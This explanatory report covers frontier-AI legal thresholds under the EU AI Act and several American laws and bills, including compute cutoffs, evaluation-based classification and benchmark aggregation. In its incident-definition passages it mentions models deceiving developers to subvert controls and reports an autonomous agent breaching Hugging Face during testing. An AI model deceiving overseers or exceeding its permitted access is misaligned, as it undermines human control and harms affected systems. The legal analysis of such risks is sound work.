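# Legal thresholds for frontier AI that depend on evaluation results

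## What a legal threshold for frontier AI is, and where test results enter it

A legal threshold for frontier AI is the line that an AI model, or the company developing it, must cross before a particular legal duty applies. "Frontier model" is the legal category for the most advanced general-purpose models, which can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate a contract without retraining for each task. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that single out these models, and a bill before Congress would do the same for the whole United States. Most of these texts define the category by the amount of computation used to train the model. Only the European Union's AI Act includes test results in the definition. Test results still matter under the American texts, but through other provisions.

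### Why the frontier gets its own rules

The California Legislature explained its reasons for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in the act's opening findings. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, legislators feared that advanced systems could acquire capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

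Sponsors of the federal bill make a similar argument. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defended the bill as aimed at a handful of companies, saying that not every developer needs the same regulation. This reasoning has a gap. California's legislators themselves noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

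Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model using twice the computation that SB 53 sets as its threshold. The company is now a "frontier developer". By the day it deploys the model, it must publish a transparency report, including the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework (a document stating how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk) and publish a summary of its risk assessment results.

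California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. Our $40 million company therefore has duties but would not face this penalty for breaching them. New York also penalizes only large frontier developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The federal bill would subject every frontier developer to penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately.

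### Five terms from the laboratory

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as a power of ten. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim reproduce a chart by the research group Epoch AI that plots the training compute of models such as GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with California's threshold drawn across it.

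A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it could be three hundred virology questions with an answer key, scored by the percentage a model gets right. "Capability evaluation" is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can do. It covers benchmarks as well as supervised trials in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with and without a model's help. A real example is an internal OpenAI test that the company says "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", which means breaking into computer systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

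The harness is the software around the model during a test: its tools, memory, prompts and limits. If testers give a model the virology questions on its own, then repeat them with a search engine and an hour of working time, they have changed only the harness. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A tester who asks each question once and marks a refusal as a wrong answer has made little effort. Another might rewrite the prompts, sample twenty answers to each question and retrain the model to stop refusing, and could then report a far higher score for what is nominally the same system.

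### What compute stands in for

Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure, and capability as a proxy for risk. Either inference can fail. A large training run can produce a mediocre model, and a capable model can remain harmless because its developer controls it tightly. According to one of the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the operative text), reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds and the tools and benchmarks for assessing capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The recital rightly applies this standard to benchmarks as well as compute, since a benchmark score is also a proxy, though it measures capability more directly than compute does.

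Definitions also differ in who writes them. The legislature writes a statutory definition, and a court starts from that wording. A regulator's definition is the interpretation or detail that an agency adds. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes guidelines on the scope of the AI Act's obligations, which the Commission adopted on 18 July 2025. They give the Commission's view of who has which obligations, but the obligations themselves come from the Act. The federal bill would instead define a "substantial modification" of a model in general terms and order an Under Secretary of Commerce to issue criteria within 180 days for deciding which modifications qualify. A company would have to read both the definition and the criteria to find out whether an update requires a new transparency report.

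### The definitions now in law or before Congress

The table follows the wording of five texts: *Article 51*, the European Commission's online edition of that article of the AI Act; California's SB 53; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315); and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced.

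| Text | Status | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | High-impact capabilities, established by evaluation and presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or a Commission decision | None in Article 51 |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
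| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026; framework duty starts 1 January 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months |

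The three state definitions of "frontier model" match almost word for word. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's matches because Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's. All three states count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The 10^26 figure appeared earlier, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

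To fall within a tier of the federal bill, a developer must meet all of that tier's financial tests, so one with very high spending and almost no revenue would fall outside both tiers, though it would still be a frontier developer. The bill's machine-readable text gives the compute figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives it as 10^26, the only reading that makes sense. The bill's wording may change. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, but the full text was still not public ten days later.

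The European entry uses 10^25 FLOP as grounds for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities, whereas the American texts use their number as the definition. A presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from one fact unless the other side disproves it, so 10^25 FLOP is only evidence of high-impact capabilities.

### Compute as the sole test

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it, but nobody can test a model until it exists. California's definition of a frontier developer relies on this, since it includes a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year, to consider how early and how easily a developer can determine whether it is covered, and whether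 outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria, although a developer's records will always be better evidence than an outside estimate.

Training compute also indicates how much money a developer has. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing Epoch AI, put the cost of a 10^25-operation training run at tens of millions of euros, and a developer that can afford that can usually afford compliance staff. Another advantage is that, unlike a test result, the operation count for a finished training run doesn't depend on the testers' choice of harness or how hard they try, so a developer cannot escape the law by testing lazily.

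But compute is a loose proxy for capability, and it gets looser over time. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to revise the European thresholds. When researchers find a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations, a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to cover. Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem, because it lets companies far behind the frontier cross a threshold that only the richest could once reach.

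It can also be hard to tell which computation counts towards a threshold. The state wording suggests that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must include the original training run in its own total, since it adds that run to any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definitions leave open whether to count the operations another model used to generate the training data. Computation that a model uses while answering a question does not count, though longer working time can improve the answer.

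Some legislators have proposed a threshold based on training cost instead of the number of computing operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover a system that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and, where an operator offers it to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The number of operations needed to reach the cost threshold would rise as computing got cheaper. Whether a system is covered would still not depend on tests of what it can do.

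These objections are stronger against compute as the final test than as a first filter. If a law uses compute only to decide who must run evaluations, a harmless model above the threshold leads only to some testing and paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is the harder case, and a law that relies on compute alone does not cover it.

### Three routes by which test results acquire legal force

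The coverage route puts evaluation into the definition of the covered model. Of the five texts, only the AI Act uses it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk", which carries extra duties, if an evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The evaluation must rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. A provider whose model meets this condition must notify the Commission under Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. A strong enough result can therefore bring in a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations. In California, New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, evaluation results cannot bring a model into the definition, so a model that used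 9 × 10^25 operations would remain outside it however high its benchmark scores.

Under the duty route, the law uses compute to define what it covers and then requires developers to test. All four American texts use this route. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for telling whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the three states, it must also describe how it applies mitigations based on the results. No legislature chose the tests or the scores, and analysts at the California State Assembly observed that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The thresholds get their legal force from a separate clause that penalises a large frontier developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If a company's framework requires certain safeguards before the sale of any model that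 passes a certain virology test, a pass creates an obligation that the Attorney General can enforce. Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill sets penalties at New York's level and extends them to a missed audit.

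The harm route depends on how a law defines a risk or an incident. All four American texts use it, mostly without mentioning tests. In the three states, a catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list and instead requires that the assistance be of a kind "not publicly available". Applying the state wording means comparing the model's help with an expert's, while the federal wording requires a comparison with what a determined person could find unaided. Both comparisons are in effect capability evaluations, and their results would serve as evidence, with no score fixed in advance. The AI Act depends on evaluations in a similar way, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

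Laws can also exclude an event from their definition of an incident because it happened during testing. The three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act all treat it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The state laws count this only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the federal bill uses nearly the same wording. The AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exclusion, for anything that happens within red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so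 the bill might not have covered it. If a regulator regarded the breach as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would make it reportable without further conditions, while the three state laws would count it only if it caused death or bodily injury.

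## The European Union's test of high-impact capabilities

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it adequately against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and access to a model, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

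### From the definition to the class

Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities count as high-impact if they "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, but the article sets no score. Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation without naming a benchmark or an evaluator.

The test's only number is in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 describes training compute as one of several "relevant approximations" for capability when the Act took effect. Under the recital, the total includes computation used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The American definitions leave open whether synthetic data generation counts, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU Act than under California law.

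Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, "when necessary", to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission uses to fill in or adjust a law under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission's online edition of Article 51, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10^25 and marks no amendment.

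Article 51(1)(b) covers individual decisions by the Commission. These depend on the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data set
- the amount of computation used in training
- the model's input and output modalities, such as text, images or sound
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
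- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

*Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risks* (2024), a guide for companies by Musch, Borrelli and Kerrigan, points to a second presumption, which concerns a model's reach and applies once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Meeting this threshold does not by itself classify the model as having systemic risk, since reach is only one of the listed criteria.

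The annex does not weight or rank the criteria, or set a minimum number that a model must satisfy. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", but one criterion may still decide the outcome. In an answer about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the European Commission took the preliminary view that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". Only one criterion concerns test results. The others measure what went into the model or how many people use it, so the Commission could make much of its case for designation without running a test.

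### What "match or exceed" leaves open

The definition in Article 3(64) allows several ways of comparing a new model with the leading ones and does not specify which to use. Suppose there are two leading models, Alder and Birch. Alder scores 90 on coding and 60 on virology, while Birch scores 70 and 85. A new model, Cedar, scores 80 on coding and 70 on virology. Cedar fails if it has to equal the best score on every task, or even on one task. It passes if matching one leading model on average is enough, because Cedar and Alder both average 75. It also passes if it only has to beat some leading model on each task, because it beats Birch on coding and Alder on virology.

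The definition also does not specify which tasks to test. It refers to capabilities in general, and Article 51(1)(a) does not limit the evaluation to dangerous ones, though a provider could reasonably argue that virology matters more than translation because the class exists because of systemic risk. The Commission has a proposal for a benchmark formula that would answer some of these questions, but the proposal has no legal force.

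It is also unclear how many models count as "the most advanced". If the comparison group contained only the single best model, very few models would qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which is a looser test than the wording of Article 3(64) suggests. The tenth-best model may well be among the most advanced, but it does not match or exceed the capabilities of the nine above it. The Commission's reading makes the class workable, but a provider could still cite the definition's wording to argue that its model falls outside the class.

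"Recorded" could refer to a developer's own launch figures, an independent laboratory's results or a public leaderboard. These can differ for the same model, especially when the testers use different harnesses. If the word covers all of them, the comparison standard rises whenever somebody finds a better way to draw out an old model's abilities. *Recital 111* allows for such late discoveries, stating that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

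Models that a developer keeps for internal use are a harder case. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under that wording, an unreleased model probably cannot set the standard for others, even if it is the strongest. But the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and expects providers to notify it before that run starts. The exclusion therefore fits poorly with the Commission's practice, and a provider could exploit the mismatch.

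### When newer models overtake an old one

The standard changes as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that it does not consider the definition to refer to "a fixed level of capabilities", and elsewhere it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A score that placed a model in the systemic-risk class in 2025 might therefore not place a new model there in 2027.

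It is less clear whether the 2025 model then leaves the systemic-risk category. Article 51(1)(a) uses the present tense, covering a model that "has" high-impact capabilities. Read literally, that condition stops being true once the frontier has moved far enough. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, which would make little sense if models could only be added.

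The procedure is poorly suited to removing a model's systemic-risk classification, however. A model's training compute can't fall, so a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations stays under the presumption unless the Commission raises the threshold. The provider's chance to rebut the presumption comes at the start, "with its notification". Article 52(5) lets providers request a reassessment, but only of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption could ask the Commission to correct the list, but Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer.

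A more basic objection to dropping older models from the class is that a model that can help a novice culture a dangerous virus keeps that ability after a better model is released. The harm depends on that ability rather than on the model's rank, which is what a relative test measures. The European Commission partly answers this objection in its Q&A, which says that membership of the class may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". Defenders of the moving standard can argue that hospitals, software companies and police forces will have had time to prepare for what an older model can do. This seems plausible for cyberattacks, where companies can patch their software, but less so for biological weapons.

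### One model, different answers

A model can be inside the class under one provision and outside it under another. Three invented models show how.

| Invented model | Evaluation, Article 51(1)(a) | Compute presumption, Article 51(2) | Commission designation, Article 51(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash: 6 × 10^24 FLOP, scores level with the leaders | Inside | No presumption | Possible, because of its capabilities |
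| Beech: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, scores far behind the leaders | Outside, if the provider can show it | Presumed inside | Possible, but hard to justify unless its reach is large |
| Elm: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, average scores, 40,000 business users in the EU | Outside | No presumption | Possible, because of its reach |

Ash is the most important case for a law that is supposed to depend on capabilities. It meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that the duties begin as soon as a model meets that condition. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, bases the duty to notify on the same condition rather than on compute.

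In footnotes to the guidelines, though, the Commission says that until it adopts a delegated act, only compute can trigger the duty to notify. The duty arises if the model passes 10^25 FLOP, or if it was made by modifying a model with high-impact capabilities and the modification passes a separate compute threshold in the guidelines. On that view, Ash's provider has every duty of a systemic-risk provider except notification. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so it would struggle to defend a fine for failing to notify when they did not require it.

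Ash's provider may not know that its model qualifies. The Act requires model evaluations only from providers already in the class, so a company below 10^25 FLOP has no duty under these provisions to run the test that would bring it in, and without a test it has no result to report. In practice, the evaluation condition depends on voluntary testing or on somebody outside the company noticing what the model can do. The Commission can then designate the model, and this power is the main safeguard against capable models with modest training runs.

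### Notification and rebuttal

Beech's provider faces the opposite problem, and its dispute begins before the model exists. Companies allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must report the estimate to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life, since later training by the same provider adds to the total.

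Under Article 52(2), the provider may send arguments with this notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk despite meeting the requirement. The provider bears the burden of proof and has two possible lines of argument.

The provider can deny that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission then asks for evidence of the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts based on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the preparation of the data, the training techniques, the modalities, the expected use of tools and the amount of text the model can handle at once. These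 details help the Commission judge whether the scores are believable. Low scores alone would be weak evidence, because they may only mean that the testers made little effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

Alternatively, the provider can concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist, but it rejects the most obvious argument, that existing or planned safeguards exempt the model, because the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could escape the duties meant to check its behavior by promising to behave well. However, it leaves providers little to argue. A provider might point to a very small and specialized group of users, since the definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach, but that definition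 also covers foreseeable harm to public health and security.

For the first kind of argument, the Commission considers whether the provider has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 instead refers to arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. Calling the presumption into question requires less than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious. A provider whose model scores well in mathematics but poorly elsewhere would probably fail under either wording.

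Two features of the assessment favor the Commission. First, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the fact that created the presumption also counts as evidence against the rebuttal. A provider has a weaker case for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if their scores are identical. Second, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If a provider notifies in January and releases the model in September, the Commission compares the capabilities forecast for September with the January frontier, which other companies may have passed by then.

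The provider must keep meeting its duties while it waits, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. It must give reasons for its decision either way. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only on the day the provider learns of the acceptance. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if a model that performed poorly in January performs much better after further training in June.

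### Designation and reassessment

For a model like Ash or Elm, the Commission has to start the designation process, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the alert about a concrete risk as a basis for designation, so an alert based only on a model having caught up with the leading models would not fit the wording. The slip has little practical effect, since the Commission could read the alert and then designate the model on its own initiative.

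The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case, the provider's duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. By contrast, after a designation under Annex XIII, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

A provider that disagrees with an Annex XIII designation can request reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The release of more capable models would seem to qualify. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

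It is still largely unknown how the Commission will use these powers. A non-exhaustive search covering the period up to December 2026 found no official list of systemic-risk models, no designation, no decision on a rebuttal and no delegated act under Article 51. An unofficial claim that the Commission had designated three models by June 2026 is unconfirmed. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 does set out detailed arrangements for evaluating general-purpose models, selecting independent experts and protecting companies' procedural rights before a fine. These evaluations could give the Commission its own test results to compare with the provider's in a dispute.

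### How the General Court treats a disputed count

If the Commission decides against a provider, the provider can ask the General Court to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the court annuls it, the Commission must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on questions of law.

The closest precedents concern the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It places extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the Union. The Act does not specify precisely how to count recipients. It empowers the Commission to set a method by delegated act, but the Commission had not done so when it designated the first platforms in April 2023, so companies had to choose their own. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU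 General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that, as a result, platforms often counted only visitors who stayed for a minimum time, which varied from 3 to 45 seconds.

Zalando, an online fashion shop that had more than 83 million monthly users, challenged its designation. The shop sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part counts as an online platform. Zalando attributed about 30 million users to that part, based on outside sellers' share of sales, which would have put the company well below the threshold. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the argument failed because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as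 having seen it.

Zalando also argued that a threshold without a settled counting method violated legal certainty, the EU principle that rules must be clear and precise. The General Court disagreed, holding that the principle does not require a rule to remove all doubt and that the missing delegated act did not invalidate the threshold, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Until the Commission adopts a method, each provider is responsible for choosing a reliable one that does not undercount its users. A Zalando spokesperson complained to Euronews (2025) of an "incoherent, uneven application of the law". The ruling may not be final, because Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). The appeal was on a Council committee's agenda in March 2026 (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the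 Court of Justice of the European Union*, 2026).

A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled against the Commission in cases brought by TikTok and Meta, which also concerned counts of active recipients. The Commission charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee in proportion to their number of active recipients. Because the platforms counted differently and some withheld their data, the Commission applied a common method using figures from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's fee decision.

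In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court approved the idea of a common method. It found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' own figures were comparable, and that equal treatment justified using the same sources for all of them. It also held that "active recipients" must have the same meaning throughout the law, whether the Commission is designating a platform or calculating a fee.

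The Commission lost because it had attached the method to individual decisions instead of putting it in a delegated act. The Digital Services Act requires a delegated act to contain the "detailed methodology" for the fees, and the count was an essential part of that methodology. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny. It argued that putting a detailed method in a delegated act would be counterproductive because the method might need yearly updates. The court replied that the legislature had provided for delegated acts because markets and technology change.

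TikTok won its case but received no immediate refund. The court annulled the decision but kept its effects in place until the Commission corrects the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It reasoned that TikTok still owed a fee in principle, and that immediate repayments could leave the Commission without money for supervision. As eucrim's *Case T-055/24* reports, the same fault decided Meta's case, and the Court of Justice of the European Union announced the same outcome for both companies. The Commission has appealed (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*), and the 12 months cannot begin while that appeal is pending.

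### Applying the rulings to AI models

The Zalando judgment would make it difficult for an AI provider to challenge Article 51 merely because the Commission has not adopted any benchmarks. It also suggests that a court would hold incomplete evidence against the provider. Zalando was at a disadvantage because it could not split its own user count, and a provider that could not show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test would be in a similar position. The AI Act supports this outcome more directly, because Article 52 expressly requires the provider to demonstrate its case.

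The analogy has limits. Everyone in the Zalando case agreed that the threshold was 45 million people, but the AI Act gives neither a number nor a unit for capabilities, and its standard changes when a competitor releases a better model. A provider therefore has a stronger legal-certainty argument than Zalando had. The Commission would answer that 10^25 FLOP gives companies a clear figure to plan around. That answer works against Beech's provider but is much less convincing against Ash's, whose model never reached the figure.

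Even the compute figure can vary with the method used to estimate it. An annex to the guidelines gives two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's architecture. Suppose they give 1.1 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^24 for the same model. Following Zalando, the provider should choose a reliable method that does not underestimate the total, so using the lower figure is risky unless the provider can explain the difference. But the Commission could not treat its preferred method as binding just because it appears in non-binding guidelines.

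The TikTok judgment is more useful to a provider that the Commission has designated. Suppose the Commission used the same ten benchmarks and passing score in every designation decision. The provider could argue that this was in effect a general method, and that Article 51(3) requires a delegated act for new benchmarks. The Commission would have a reasonable defense. The fee provisions in TikTok required a detailed method in a delegated act, whereas Article 51(3) applies only "when necessary", and Article 52(4) expressly allows individual decisions based on Annex XIII. That defense would be stronger if the Commission chose tests to suit each model than if it used one standard test. The Commission would therefore have an incentive to avoid a standard test, which would treat companies more equally but require the slower delegated-act procedure.

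Requiring the Commission to give the term one consistent meaning could also help providers. The Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" loosely when it takes the term to mean that a model is among the most advanced. If it applied a strict reading to one company's rebuttal and a loose one to another's designation, the disadvantaged company would have a good argument based on the TikTok judgment.

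A provider that won on procedural grounds might still have to wait for relief. If the General Court annulled a designation because the Commission had used the wrong kind of act, the court could leave the provider's duties in place while the Commission started again, as the court did with the fees. The case for keeping the duties in place would be weaker if the court found that the model did not belong in the class at all, because in the fee case TikTok's obligation to pay some fee was never in doubt.

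## Turning benchmark scores into a legal classification

Article 3(64) sets the threshold at capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify a score. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) show how a regulator could set one. They combine a model's benchmark results into a single number and compare it with the number for a named existing model, called the reference model. This is one possible reading of "match or exceed", and it lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a model that is poor at science can still reach the threshold if it is good enough at coding.

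Hobbhahn and two colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which released it in October 2025 with five other outside studies on general-purpose models. According to a disclaimer at the front, the study does not represent the Commission's position. It also leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The Commission seems in no hurry to settle the matter. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed rules on systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside in 2026.

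The study's scores date from early 2025 and come from a trial run with known faults. They illustrate the arithmetic but don't indicate how today's models perform.

### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues would admit a benchmark if researchers and companies generally accept it, if it measures general capability or a skill the other tests miss, if anyone can obtain all its questions, and if it doesn't take too much money or work to run. As rough guides, they suggest more than 100 citations, no more than $1,000 in computing fees and no more than three days' work for one skilled person. They would remove a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, since it can then no longer distinguish between them. The regulator, or whoever selects the tests, would make the final decision on most of these points.

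The proposal uses six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice knowledge questions with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. HumanEval tests programming. The last two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test how well a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning projects. To save money, the proposal uses only a subset of each of these two.

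The worked example uses only the first four, so its formula doesn't measure agentic work. The basket also has no dedicated test of biological or hacking skills, because it is meant to find the most advanced models rather than the most dangerous ones. Other studies in the series cover safety benchmarks and a model's reach.

Public questions let companies assess their own models, but the questions can also end up in training data, which inflates scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that the regulator might keep some tests hidden. The rule on saturated benchmarks would not remove HumanEval, because the three best scores in their table, 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 percent, are not close enough to the ceiling. Yet they suspected by May 2025 that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for questions with wrong answer keys, but would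 then have to defend that decision.

### From four scores to one number

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so Hobbhahn and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale. They ran 33 models on the four tests, then subtracted each test's average from every score on it and divided the result by the test's standard deviation. On HumanEval, the average is about 72.5 percent and the standard deviation is about 23 points, so GPT-4o's 90.2 percent becomes 0.75. On GPQA-diamond, the average is about 39 percent and the standard deviation is about 15 points, so GPT-4o's 43.9 percent becomes 0.30.

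The next step is to combine the four standardized scores. Each model can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each test. The points form an elongated cloud, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI found this pattern across many benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. Of all the weighted sums whose squared weights add up to one, this one varies the most across the models.

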